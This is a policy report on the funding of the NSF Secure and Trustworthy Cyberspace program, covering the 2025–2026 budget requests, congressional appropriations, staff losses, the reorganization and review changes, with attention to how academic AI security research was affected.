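# The NSF Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program under the 2025 budget cuts and agency restructuring

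## What is SaTC, and how did it fund AI security research before the cuts?

The Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program (SaTC) is the US National Science Foundation's (NSF) main grant program for academic research on computer security and privacy. It covers cryptography, hardware, software, networks and the behaviour of the people who use them, and also funds research on the security of AI systems. In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting NSF's budget by 57 percent, while the agency was losing staff and reorganizing. Congress rejected most of the cut, but money for NSF's established research directorates still fell in 2026. It is hard to tell how much these changes affected university researchers in AI security without knowing how SaTC was funded and how it spent its money beforehand.

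NSF is an independent federal agency that Congress created in 1950. It runs no laboratories of its own and gives grants to more than 2,000 universities, schools and other organizations. It supplies about a quarter of federal support for basic research at academic institutions, according to NSF's *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, the program's call for proposals of December 2024. In computer science the share is 78 percent, according to *NSF FY2025 Request* (2024), a budget analysis by the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university computing departments. A security researcher who is turned down by NSF has few other federal sources of money for basic research.

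### Who pays for SaTC

SaTC draws on several of NSF's directorates, each of which covers a group of disciplines. The Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) leads the program. *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*, a chapter of NSF's budget request for fiscal year (FY) 2023, gives each directorate's share of the program. A US fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is numbered by the year in which it ends.

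| Directorate | FY2021, spent ($ million) | FY2023, requested ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) | 70.81 | 75.81 |
| STEM Education | 59.99 | 75.00 |
| Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Engineering | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Mathematical and Physical Sciences | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| Total | 139.31 | 159.31 |

NSF counts CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service towards SaTC's education goal. CyberCorps pays for students to study cybersecurity in return for a period of public service. The Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2025 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2024) puts CyberCorps at $59.99 million in FY2021. The education directorate contributed exactly that amount to SaTC, so on paper its whole contribution was the CyberCorps budget. SaTC also made education grants to universities, and the money for those must have come from either the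 CyberCorps line or somewhere outside NSF's table.

Excluding education, SaTC's FY2021 total was $79.32 million, and CISE paid 89 percent of it. That is a much better baseline for research than the headline $139 million. Growth in the headline figure can also mislead, because $15 million of the extra $20 million that NSF wanted by FY2023 was for education. Congress provided $69 million for CyberCorps in FY2023, up from $63 million in FY2022.

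CISE's budget was about $1.04 billion in FY2023, according to CRA, so SaTC at the requested level would have been roughly 7 percent of that. In the FY2025 request, the Biden administration's last, NSF again listed SaTC among CISE's major investments and named "security and resilience of AI systems" as one of the program's subjects.

NSF dates SaTC to FY2012 in its budget papers. In the *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement* (2023), a research agenda that NSF staff commissioned, security professors McDaniel and Koushanfar put the start in 2007. The earlier date probably includes predecessor programs, and FY2012 is the safer date to use for funding.

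### From a budget request to a signed grant

Four different sums of money can all pass for "NSF's budget", and the differences matter for everything that happened in 2025 and 2026.

The President starts the process by sending Congress a *budget request*, which has no legal force. Congress then passes an *appropriation*, which sets the amount the agency may spend. The two amounts can differ widely in an ordinary year. For FY2024, the Biden administration requested $11.31 billion for NSF and Congress provided $9.06 billion, according to the Council of Graduate Schools.

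Congress usually leaves it to NSF to divide research money among its directorates, according to CRA, and NSF sets out that division in a *current plan*. The plan can come late. In March 2024, almost halfway through FY2024, CRA still had no figure for CISE because Congress had only just finished the appropriation. NSF also had no FY2025 plan to compare with its FY2026 request, so its *National Science Foundation Summary Table* for FY2026 uses the FY2024 current plan instead.

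SaTC is therefore one level below the directorates, and Congress normally sets funding above the directorate level. Neither a cut to NSF's appropriation nor its restoration necessarily extends to SaTC.

The fourth sum is the *obligation*, the legal commitment of money to a particular grant, which comes at the end of a long process. NSF first publishes a *solicitation*, a call for proposals that gives the rules, deadlines and expected funding. A university then submits a proposal on behalf of its researchers. A *program officer*, an NSF scientist or educator, handles the proposal and usually recruits three to ten outside experts to review it. They judge whether it will advance knowledge (its intellectual merit) and benefit society (its broader impacts). The program officer weighs their advice and recommends an award or a rejection to the director of the division, the unit below a directorate.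 NSF aims to reach that point within six months.

A proposal can still stall after its reviewers and program officer support it, because NSF's grants office must review its business, financial and policy aspects, and only a grants and agreements officer can commit the money. NSF explicitly warns applicants that encouragement from a program officer does not commit the agency to funding, and that a university that starts spending before that officer signs the award does so at its own risk.

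NSF awards SaTC money as either standard or continuing grants. It commits the full amount of a standard grant at the outset but commits a continuing grant in instalments, so part of any year's SaTC money goes to projects that NSF chose in earlier years.

### The SaTC 2.0 terms

NSF rewrote the program's rules in December 2024 and changed its title to Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0). Under the new terms NSF offered:

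- research awards of up to $1.2 million over as long as four years;
- education awards of up to $500,000 over three years, or $600,000 where security experts worked with education researchers (NSF later paused this category);
- "seedling" awards of up to $300,000 over two years, on special topics that NSF would announce in separate letters.

The previous call had the same $1.2 million ceiling for research. Its terms are in NSF's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, an archived page that has the new name but describes the old call. The old call split research into small projects (up to $600,000) and medium ones, and capped most education awards at $400,000. It also had a category for turning finished research into working tools. NSF dropped that category in the new call, so applicants with such projects had to look to TIP, the agency's technology directorate. NSF also limited each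 researcher to two research proposals in any twelve months.

*Funding Opportunity* (2024), a summary for universities by the government-relations firm Lewis-Burke Associates, noted that the Engineering Directorate had taken part in the old call but did not join the new one. This was a small loss of funding, since Engineering had contributed $3.25 million in FY2021, about 4 percent of the non-education money.

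NSF expected to spend about $60 million a year on roughly 75 awards, 60 for research and 15 for education, an average of $800,000 each. If every education award reached its $500,000 cap, the research awards would average $875,000, well under their cap.

This $60 million and the $139 million for FY2021 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that SaTC had lost more than half its money before anyone proposed a cut. The $60 million was a forecast for awards under one solicitation, "dependent on the availability of funds". The $139 million was a year's actual spending on everything NSF classed under SaTC, including $60 million for CyberCorps, which has its own application process. NSF also notes that the $139 million may overlap with other topics and programs, so it can include security grants that researchers won through other calls. Subtracting CyberCorps leaves $79 million,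 which is the nearest fair comparison with the $60 million forecast, though it still compares actual spending with a rounded estimate.

NSF set the first target date for SaTC 2.0 proposals for 29 September 2025, the day before FY2025 ended, and the next for 26 January 2026. Researchers could submit earlier, but they risked missing a review panel. With six months for review, NSF would have to fund most of the first SaTC 2.0 awards from its FY2026 budget, which the White House later proposed to cut.

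### What counts as AI security research

AI security research here means work on attacks against AI systems and defences against those attacks. An attacker can poison a model's training data so that it learns something false, or craft *adversarial inputs*, which contain small, deliberate changes that cause a trained model to make errors. An attacker can also copy a proprietary model by sending it enough queries, or get it to output private data from its training set.

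Using AI to defend other computers is a separate field from AI security. A project to build a neural network that spots malware in network traffic counts as AI security research here only if the researchers also study how an attacker might fool the model.

NSF's SaTC 2.0 topic "cybersecurity and artificial intelligence" combines research on securing AI with research on using AI for security. It covers attacks on AI systems, criminals' use of AI, AI for detecting intrusions, and machine learning that preserves privacy. McDaniel and Koushanfar's research agenda separates these areas further, placing robust machine learning and the security of reinforcement learning under different headings from "ML/AI for Security". NSF excludes proposals that focus mainly on offensive techniques, so SaTC researchers who develop attacks on models generally have to do so to improve defences.

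### Three awards from 2018

The largest of these awards created the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning. Penn State announced it as a five-year, $9.98 million grant led by the computer scientist Patrick McDaniel, who later co-authored the 2023 research agenda. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Wisconsin, Virginia and UC San Diego shared the work. The grant made up about an eighth of SaTC's new portfolio that year, which came to $78.2 million across more than 225 projects, according to UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

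The center worked on adversarial inputs to trained models, corruption of training data, and the abuse of machine learning, including fake content and model theft. *The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (McDaniel, Hasan and colleagues, 2022), a poster for a meeting of SaTC grantees, reported among other results that up to 80 percent of the adversarial examples from leading attack methods broke rules that network traffic and program files have to obey. For example, an attacker who alters a connection record at random may produce something that no real network could carry. Enforcing the rules on the invalid examples restored up to 34 percent of the model's accuracy. Both figures are the highest reported, but they suggest that part of the measured weakness of these systems came from attacks that could never happen.

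The team also built a detector that runs statistical tests on a neural network's internal layers to catch inputs that are adversarial or unlike the training data. In a third, mathematical result, the team found that when classes lie far enough apart, a simple linear classifier needs no more training data to be robust, meaning that small changes to an input cannot fool it, than to be merely accurate. It had seemed possible that robust classifiers would always need more.

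This work was on classifiers, and most of it predated ChatGPT. In July 2023, three months before the center's grant ran out, McDaniel and Koushanfar wrote that researchers still had a limited understanding of how well large generative models withstand attacks. A successor would have had plenty to do, but neither SaTC 2.0 nor the call before it had a category for a project of that size. The $1.2 million ceiling is about an eighth of what the center received.

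More typical awards were far smaller. CPS-VO's *Towards Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* lists a "small" project at MIT, running from August 2018 to July 2021, that studied whether machine learning could withstand malicious tampering in safety-sensitive uses. A "medium" project at Columbia over the same three years aimed to develop methods to test, verify and debug deep neural networks. CPS-VO's *Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Network Based AI* gives the example of an attack that makes an AI system mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign.

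### Counting the money

NSF publishes funding totals for SaTC and for AI as a whole ($635.65 million in its FY2024 current plan), but not for AI security. AI security lies somewhere in the overlap, and because a single grant can count towards both totals, its funding can't be calculated from them. Anyone who wants a figure has to add up individual award records.

The usual way to estimate SaTC's funding for AI security has three steps, each of which can introduce errors. The first is to find SaTC's awards, which NSF lists on its website and most of which have titles that begin with "SaTC". The second is to read the abstracts and keep the projects that study attacks on AI or defences for it. The third is to add up those projects' obligations by fiscal year.

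Searching award titles for the SaTC label misses some projects. Penn State lists an NSF project on adversarial attacks and machine learning from untrusted models that began in August 2019 under CAREER, NSF's scheme for young faculty, and its title has no SaTC label. Searching abstracts for words like "machine learning" returns too much, including projects that only use machine learning to detect malware. NSF's own keywords would not help much, since the closest entry on its fixed list for SaTC 2.0 is "data science, ML, and AI", which covers both research on attacks against machine learning and research that uses it as a security tool. Somebody has to read the abstracts and decide which projects count, and two careful readers will disagree about some of them.

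The amounts are also easy to miscount, as the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning shows. When several universities share a project, NSF often gives each its own award record. Penn State's award, *End-to-End Trustworthiness of Machine-Learning Systems*, is listed at $4,971,520, about half of the project's $9.98 million, because the rest went to the partners. Grantome, a website that republishes federal grant data, lists $2,954,421 for the same Penn State award under FY2018. The difference is probably later instalments. Counting only the lead university's record would miss half the project, while crediting every partner with the press-release figure would count the same $10 million several times. Assigning the full amount to 2018 would overstate funding that year and understate it in later years, a serious error when the question is whether funding rose or fell.

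## What would the proposed cut have done to SaTC, and what did Congress enact?

NSF expected to pay for most of the first SaTC 2.0 awards out of its FY2026 budget. On 30 May 2025, the Trump administration asked Congress to set that budget at $3,903 million, 56.9 percent below the FY2024 plan of $9,060 million, the last one available for comparison. The budget of CISE, SaTC's main funder, would have fallen by 65.0 percent, from $989.35 million to $346.27 million.

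### The FY2026 request

The other directorates that pay into SaTC faced even deeper cuts, as the summary table from NSF shows.

| Directorate | FY2024 plan ($ million) | FY2026 request ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) | 989.35 | 346.27 | −65.0% |
| Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences | 290.29 | 94.00 | −67.6% |
| Mathematical and Physical Sciences | 1,554.21 | 515.28 | −66.8% |
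| Engineering | 740.80 | 185.20 | −75.0% |
| STEM Education | 1,154.31 | 288.43 | −75.0% |
| NSF total | 9,060.00 | 3,903.15 | −56.9% |

NSF proposed cutting every CISE division by 65 percent, and CISE's spending on advanced manufacturing, wireless networks and microelectronics by the same percentage. Budget officials seem to have applied one rate to the whole directorate without weighing fields of computing against each other. They made exceptions for AI, where CISE's spending would have fallen much less, and quantum information science, where it would not have fallen at all.

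The administration gave only general reasons for the proposed cut, and none was an argument against security research in particular. The National Science Foundation's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* (2025) described the budget as "a strategic alignment of resources in a constrained fiscal environment". The budget would favour research that complemented private-sector work and could drive economic growth or strengthen US technological leadership. The agency also cited a policy of investing in "programs that serve all Americans equally". It named AI, quantum information science and its technology directorate, TIP, as the priorities, although TIP's budget would have fallen by 43 percent.

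NSF expected the proposed cut to reduce the number of graduate students working on its grants or holding its fellowships from 41,500 to 12,400, and the number of senior researchers from 60,400 to 16,900.

### An estimate for SaTC

No official figure exists for the cut to SaTC. NSF listed the program among the request's acronyms, under "NSF-Wide Investments", but left out the chapter and funding lines it had in the FY2023 request. The only part of SaTC with its own figure was the CyberCorps scholarship scheme. The administration requested $21.7 million for it, 65.5 percent less than in FY2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), a briefing for Congress.

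The simplest estimate for the research grants assumes that SaTC would have shrunk by 65 percent, in line with CISE. NSF expected to spend about $60 million a year on SaTC 2.0 awards, so the cut would have left about $21 million. That is enough for 17 research awards at the $1.2 million ceiling, down from 50. Most awards would be smaller, and at the $800,000 average that NSF's forecast implied, the number drops from 75 to 26.

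Applying each directorate's own proposed cut to what it paid into SaTC in FY2021 gives almost the same result. Excluding the education money, SaTC's $79.3 million would have fallen 65.6 percent, to $27.3 million. The partners' deeper cuts barely change the total because CISE provides so much of the funding.

Both calculations probably understate the loss to new awards, because instalments on older continuing grants take some of each year's money. CISE put $70.8 million into SaTC in FY2021, and a 65 percent cut would leave $24.8 million. If, for illustration, $15 million were due to older projects in either case, funding for new projects would fall from $55.8 million to $9.8 million, a drop of 82 percent. NSF could have trimmed the instalments too, but then researchers with existing grants would have taken the loss.

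### Could AI security have been spared?

The assumption of a uniform 65 percent cut is least convincing for AI security, because the administration proposed raising AI spending across NSF slightly, from $635.65 million to $655.23 million. If officials counted research on attacks against AI systems as AI research, that work might have kept most of its funding while the rest of SaTC shrank sharply.

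NSF's AI table shows that CISE's AI spending, the figure that matters here, would have fallen from $342.18 million to $284.54 million, or 16.8 percent. All the growth would have been in other directorates, mainly biology (from $20 million to $50 million), the geosciences (from about $2 million to $24 million), and mathematics and the physical sciences (from $73 million to $90 million). Those directorates have good reasons to use AI as a scientific tool but much less reason to study how an attacker might poison it.

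AI would have lost 16.8 percent of its funding, far less than the 65 percent cut to CISE as a whole, so its share of the directorate's budget would have risen from 35 percent in FY2024 to 82 percent. Funding for everything else in CISE, including cryptography, networks, programming languages and the theory of computation, would have fallen roughly 90 percent, from about $647 million to about $62 million.

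That subtraction treats AI as separate from CISE's other research areas, but the categories overlap. CISE's proposed spending on quantum science, wireless, manufacturing, microelectronics and biotechnology adds up to $77 million, which is more than the $62 million left outside AI, so at least $15 million must appear under more than one heading. A SaTC grant on adversarial inputs could likewise have counted as both security and AI.

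The request's wording would have helped such a grant. The National Science Foundation listed "the interplay of AI and cybersecurity" and the robustness of AI-based decisions among the kinds of AI research it planned to support. A program officer could have cited either item to defend a project on poisoned training data, but would have had a harder time defending one on secure hardware.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that a quarter of SaTC's $60 million went to AI security. If AI security funding fell 16.8 percent and the rest fell 90 percent, AI security would keep about $12.5 million and all other security research about $4.5 million. The whole program would be smaller than under the flat estimate, and AI security would make up roughly three quarters of it.

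So the request would have allowed NSF to protect AI security from the cut, but it reserved no money for that purpose. CISE's AI budget also had to support the national AI research institutes and other large commitments, and "the interplay of AI and cybersecurity" was one entry in a long list. The flat estimate is a reasonable central guess for SaTC as a whole. For AI security alone, the loss could have ranged from modest to severe, depending on choices NSF never had to make.

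### What Congress enacted

Appropriators in both chambers rejected the request well before they agreed on how much to give NSF. The Senate committee reported a bill with $9.0 billion for NSF on 17 July 2025, and the House committee reported one with $7.0 billion on 12 September. Neither bill set an amount for CISE, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Congress had not finished NSF's appropriation when FY2026 began on 1 October, and the government shut down for 43 days. On 12 November the President signed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that kept NSF at its FY2025 level until 30 January 2026. That level was $9,060 million, the same as in FY2024, although it included $234 million for construction projects that the President had cancelled.

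Negotiators from the two chambers settled on $8.75 billion in early January. The House passed the bill 397 to 28 and the Senate passed it 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service. The President signed it on 23 January 2026. The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service and from *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026) by COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science research.

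| Account ($ million) | FY2025 law | FY2026 request | House bill | Senate bill | FY2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 7,176.5 | 2,987.7 | 6,373.0 (includes education) | 7,176.5 | 7,176.5 |
| STEM education | 1,172.0 | 288.4 | no separate amount | 1,000.0 | 938.3 |
| Facilities construction | 234.0 | 251.0 | 251.0 | 350.0 | 251.0 |
| Operations and award management | 448.0 | 355.0 | 355.0 | 444.0 | 355.0 |
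| NSF total | 9,060.0 | 3,903.2 | 7,000.0 | 9,000.0 | 8,750.0 |

Congress kept the research account, which funds CISE and the other research directorates, at exactly its FY2025 level, before inflation. COSSA reports a 14 percent reduction in this account because it counts STEM education in the FY2025 amount but not in the FY2026 amount.

NSF's total fell by $310 million. Education lost $234 million and operations lost $93 million, partly offset by a small increase for construction. Congress refused to cut research funding, but it cut the operations account, which pays for the staff who award that funding, to the $355 million the administration had requested.

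### The 5 percent directive

NSF divides its research account among directorates itself, so flat funding for the account doesn't guarantee flat funding for CISE. Congressional negotiators tried to limit that discretion in the explanatory statement accompanying the law. They told NSF to spread funding equitably and said that "no directorate shall receive more than a 5 percent reduction" from its FY2024 level.

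Congress didn't enact a separate amount for CISE in FY2024, so the natural baseline is the $989.35 million in NSF's plan. That puts the floor at about $940 million, 2.7 times the administration's request. If CISE had kept its AI spending at the FY2024 level, it would still have had almost $600 million for everything else, compared with the $62 million implied by the request. If SaTC's budget had changed in proportion to CISE's, it would have lost at most $3 million of its $60 million.

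NSF could afford to comply. Its research account was the same size as in FY2024, so it could have kept every directorate at its FY2024 level, and the 5 percent margin allowed it to shift some money between fields.

The directive is weaker in law than the dollar amounts in the bill because it is in the explanatory statement. The House Rules Committee Democrats' page of documents for the House debate, *H.R. 6938* (2026), lists that statement separately from the bill, as a text prepared for insertion in the Congressional Record. According to Legisletter's summary of the law, *H.R. 6938* (2026), the Act gives the statement the same practical weight as guidance from a conference committee, which normally reconciles House and Senate bills. But the Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that what committees write about how an agency should spend a lump sum does not legally bind the agency.

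Agencies usually follow such instructions anyway, because the same committees write their next budget. This political sanction works only if an agency fears it. Widder (2026) calculated in *IMHO* that NSF funded all six of its traditional research directorates below the floor in FY2026.

### What Congress wrote about AI and cybersecurity

Protecting CISE would not by itself protect SaTC, which is one level below it. Appropriators often name programs they care about in the reports accompanying their bills. COSSA notes that the directives in the earlier House and Senate reports carried over to the final agreement unless negotiators stated otherwise.

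The NSF chapter of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 119-44* names dozens of programs, telescopes and research topics. SaTC is not among them, and neither is cybersecurity research. The committee came closest in four places:

- It provided at least the FY2024 level for AI research across NSF.
- It encouraged NSF to fund work on the transparency, interpretability and explainability of AI, meaning methods for working out why a model produces a given output.
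- It recommended $63 million for CyberCorps, almost three times the administration's figure.
- It encouraged NSF's statistics centre to study the national cybersecurity workforce.

The interpretability passage is the closest to AI security, since a method for examining a model's internals might reveal tampering. But the committee only encouraged this work and set no amount for it, and NSF could comply without funding any projects on attacks. NSF could also meet the AI floor by spending more on AI for biology and less on AI in CISE, which is the pattern the administration had proposed.

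The House committee told NSF to prioritize research that serves national security, "including initiatives to advance AI and quantum computing", in a passage that COSSA quotes. AI security would fit that description well, but so would many other subjects. The final agreement also included $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives researchers access to computing power. That could help an academic group test attacks on larger models, but it doesn't pay for the researchers.

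The protections Congress put around SaTC therefore did not name the program, so NSF's leaders could shrink it or shift it towards AI without contradicting anything appropriators had written about security research.

### The FY2027 request and the unfinished appropriation

Ten weeks after the FY2026 law, the administration asked for much the same cut again. The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), dated 3 April, seeks $3.963 billion in ordinary annual funding, about 55 percent below the $8.75 billion Congress provided for FY2026. A further $900 million would pay for an Antarctic icebreaking vessel, not research grants.

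The administration again requests $346.27 million for CISE and $655.23 million for AI across NSF, the same amounts as in its FY2026 request. SaTC again appears in the list of acronyms but not in the table of contents. The FY2026 estimate therefore still applies, and SaTC would receive about $21 million a year if its budget shrank in proportion to CISE's.

Two differences matter for SaTC. The administration now proposes no money for the Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences directorate, which NSF plans to close. The directorate supplied about 5 percent of SaTC's non-education money in FY2021, and its field includes how people behave when they use computers. NSF also ties its investments to the Genesis Mission, an administration initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. A budget line that stays at $655 million could therefore fund more use of AI in science and less research on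 AI itself.

Congress has so far responded much as it did the first time. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026, according to *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026), a notice from AERA, an association of education researchers. The bill again provides $7.0 billion for NSF, which is now a 20 percent cut, and takes no position on closing the social sciences directorate, as COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) notes.

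Senate appropriators did not publish their draft until 12 November, and it would increase NSF's funding, according to McKenzie (2026) in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. NSF would receive about $8.83 billion, less than 1 percent above FY2026. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, reports that the senators reject closing the social sciences directorate, object to the administration's failure to respect the earlier limit on directorate cuts, and want NSF to publish its funding opportunities on time.

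The final FY2026 total was much closer to the Senate's number than to the House's. A similar outcome for FY2027 would keep NSF near its present size, but the two chambers had not reached a deal as of early December 2026. NSF is operating under another continuing resolution, which expires on 11 December.

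## How did staff losses and the reorganization change the way SaTC works?

Congress kept NSF's research account level for FY2026 but cut the account that pays its staff by about a fifth. By then, roughly a third of the staff had left. NSF had also abolished the divisions whose directors used to approve SaTC awards and loosened its rules on how many experts must review a proposal. As of December 2026, SaTC still accepts research proposals but no longer accepts education proposals.

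### Staff losses from February 2025

*NSF layoffs in 2025* (Buntz, 2025) reports that NSF's leaders told staff in early February 2025 that the agency might lay off 375 to 750 people. On 18 February it dismissed about 168 people, a tenth of its workforce, in one morning, many over Zoom. At least 86 were probationary employees, who are easier to dismiss. In early March, after court challenges and new guidance from the federal personnel office, NSF reinstated 84 of the probationary employees with back pay. It did not rehire the experts it had employed intermittently.

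Far more people left through resignation offers. Under the government's deferred resignation program, employees agreed to leave at a later date and stayed on the payroll until then. About 120 people at NSF accepted the first offer, union sources told reporters. NSF went on to hold three rounds, and those who accepted typically left on 30 September 2025, according to Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Plans to Boost Staffing, Halve Grant Solicitations* (2026). Micah Cheatham, NSF's chief management officer, said that "almost all" of the cuts came through voluntary actions. Calling them voluntary is generous, since people were weighing these offers while the agency planned layoffs.

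The layoffs targeted senior managers. In May 2025, NSF planned to cut its senior executive posts from 143 to 59, according to a *Science* report reposted by apicciano, a City University of New York blog. NSF paused these layoffs, then restarted them on 28 July (Bravender, 2025, *Science agency cuts senior career jobs*).

NSF also planned to cut its temporary workers from 368 to 70, according to COSSA's *Latest from the White House (May 13)*. The remaining posts would go to AI, biotechnology, nuclear energy, quantum science and translational science (turning research into products). The 368 appear to include *rotators*, scientists on loan from universities for a year or two. In October 2024, rotators held executive posts in all eight research directorates and made up almost 10 percent of NSF's supervisors, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF’s Use of Non-Federal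 Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025).

The Inspector General, NSF's internal watchdog, objected to that arrangement because rotators were rating and disciplining federal employees, which federal personnel guidance prohibits. NSF fixed this in October 2025 by moving those employees under federal supervisors, which it could have done without eliminating four fifths of its temporary posts.

The size of the total loss depends on who is counted. In February 2026 Cheatham put the workforce at about 1,300, which he called "too low". He said it had fallen 35 percent in a year, which implies a starting point of about 2,000. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges for the U.S. National Science Foundation in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists 1,735 employees in FY2024 and a target of 1,297 for FY2026, a cut of 25 percent.

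These two sets of figures can't have been counted the same way. *National Science Board Convenes* (2026), a report by FABBS, an association of behavioral and brain science societies, describes an NSF plan to hire enough people to get back up to the FY2026 target. NSF would not need that plan if Cheatham's 1,300 people already met the target. Most likely, Cheatham counted rotators and other temporary workers, and the budget target did not. In September 2026, *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, by the policy analyst Widder (2026), still put the loss since January 2025 at roughly a third, so any new hiring had made little difference. The cut to NSF's operations account also leaves it little room to hire beyond the target.

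There is no public figure for how many program officers SaTC or CISE lost. When NSF published the SaTC 2.0 call in December 2024, it listed 17 staff contacts: 11 in CISE, three in education, two in mathematics and one in the social sciences. The program's NSF page still lists the same 17 names under divisions that no longer exist, so it doesn't show who remains. If SaTC lost people at the same rate as the agency, about 11 of the 17 would be left. The actual number could be higher, because NSF's leaders told the Board that they had prioritized employees with expertise in AI and quantum science, or lower if many of the 17 were rotators.

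### The new structure

On 8 May 2025, officials told staff that they were abolishing all 37 of NSF's divisions and sharply reducing the number of programs within them (Mervis, 2025, *NSF faces radical shake-up as officials abolish its 37 divisions*). Division directors and their deputies would lose their titles. On 15 December, NSF announced a new structure that kept the directorates and replaced the divisions with *sections*.

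CISE previously had three divisions and the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure. NSF (2026) listed six units in a letter to researchers at the start of the year. These descriptions follow NSF's *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*.

- Human-Centered Computing and Education funds research on people, computing and learning.
- Cyber, Physical and Intelligent Systems funds technologies that have to operate safely and reliably around people.
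- Computing and AI Foundations covers AI, machine learning, data, algorithms and communications.
- Software and Systems Foundations supports new models and technologies of computing.
- Center Scale and Testbeds handles large centers and shared test facilities.
- The Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which keeps its old name, provides computing facilities for researchers.

SaTC is now in NSF's Cyber, Physical and Intelligent Systems section, alongside robotics. NSF's *Cyber, Physical and Intelligent Systems* lists "security, privacy and trust in cyberspace" among the section's subjects. It also lists a program posted on 5 December 2024, with a next date of 28 September 2026, and both dates match those of SaTC 2.0.

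This puts SaTC in a different section from most of CISE's machine learning research. A proposal on poisoned training data needs reviewers who understand attackers and reviewers who understand how models learn, and program officers must now work across sections to find them. SaTC and most machine learning research were already separated in 2024, however, when eight of SaTC's eleven CISE contacts worked in the Division of Computer and Network Systems and only one worked in the Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, which covered much of CISE's AI research.

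In its statement on the realignment, NSF justified the change by saying that fewer layers would bring "faster response times for review and making awards". In CISE, however, a section sits between program and directorate just as a division did, so it is unclear which layer was removed, and the number of these units has grown from four to six. NSF did cut the number of senior managers, which may speed up decisions on its own. But the *Science* report from May 2025 described a plan to add a layer of review. Until then, a division director's agreement with the program officer had been the final step for all but the biggest grants.

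The change also looks uneven across SaTC's partners. The mathematics and physical sciences directorate turned its five divisions into sections, while NSF's statement still lists divisions for the education and social sciences directorates. That list may be out of date, because the Inspector General includes replacing divisions among the actions NSF has completed.

According to the NSF Office of Inspector General, the new sections focus on five priorities: AI, quantum information science, biotechnology, nuclear energy and translational science. Cybersecurity is not one of them, so SaTC program officers have one more reason to present work on attacks on AI models as AI research.

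The emphasis on AI has also drawn leaders away from CISE. Ellen Zegura, its acting head, had moved to the NSF Director's office by spring 2026 to work on AI across the agency, and Dilma Da Silva, another former acting head, had moved there to work on quantum science, according to a later NSF letter. Both had also been division directors, so CISE lost their knowledge of the old system while it was setting up the new one.

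### Fewer reviews and more discretion

Program officers usually recruited three to ten reviewers for each proposal. They now have "greater discretion in determining the number of reviews", according to the NSF letter, which includes no minimum.

According to a blog post by Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software, NSF lowered the minimum number of reviews from three to two, allowed its own staff to write one of them, and made panel discussions optional. Under these rules, a proposal could be decided with only one outside review. The post misdates the 2025 government shutdown to 2024, so its details need confirmation from a better source.

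NSF presents the change as a way to reduce work for its staff and outside reviewers. It also has trouble finding reviewers in fields with small research communities or fast-moving technology, according to FASEB's *Washington Update* (2026), a newsletter from a federation of biology societies. AI security has both problems. Many of its experts have worked together, so conflict-of-interest rules bar them from reviewing each other's proposals. NSF plans to revise those rules first, and it wants to give 75 percent of applicants a decision within six months. Fast decisions matter more in AI security than in most fields because the models a team proposes to attack or defend may be obsolete within a year.

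Critics focus on who makes the decisions. In *Trump officials take steps toward a radically different NSF*, Mervis described an emerging agency that would concentrate on a few economically useful fields and depend much less on scientists on leave from universities, who bring new ideas. The Inspector General credits NSF with "significant progress" on its workforce but warns of a "substantial loss of institutional knowledge".

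These losses make the new discretion riskier. A program officer who does not specialize in adversarial inputs can spot an eccentric review when three or four others disagree with it. If there are only two reviews and they conflict, the officer has to know the subject well enough to tell which one is wrong. NSF has kept its review criteria but may apply them less reliably. An experienced program officer with two good reviews may still do better than a weak panel, and NSF has published no results that would settle the question.

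NSF is trying other review methods too. Brian Stone, who is performing the duties of the NSF director, described two in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (2026). "Golden Tickets" would let one reviewer champion an exceptional proposal that a panel might reject. Distributed review, which usually means that applicants assess one another's proposals, would reduce the administrative burden. In October 2026, NSF announced an Office of Metascience to study such methods and publish the findings. Golden Tickets could help researchers with unusual ideas for defending AI systems, but Stone announced them for NSF in general, not for SaTC specifically.

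Political control of grants is a separate worry. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed letting political appointees approve grants and letting agencies terminate active ones at any time if their priorities changed. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that NSF planned to align its own rules with the proposal but withdrew that plan in November. The withdrawal matters to SaTC because its projects run for up to four years, during which an agency's priorities could change more than once. NSF is still revising its grant policies to comply with an August 2025 executive order on grantmaking oversight.

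### The Board and the social sciences directorate

In April 2026 the White House fired the entire National Science Board, which governs NSF and independently advises Congress and the President. Widder reports that the seats were still empty in September and argues that the government made the dismissal possible in 2012, when it stopped requiring Senate confirmation for Board members.

The Board had recently released a three-year study of merit review, based on staff surveys, focus groups and public comments. NSF says the study will inform its reforms, but the people who oversaw it are no longer on the Board to judge how NSF uses it.

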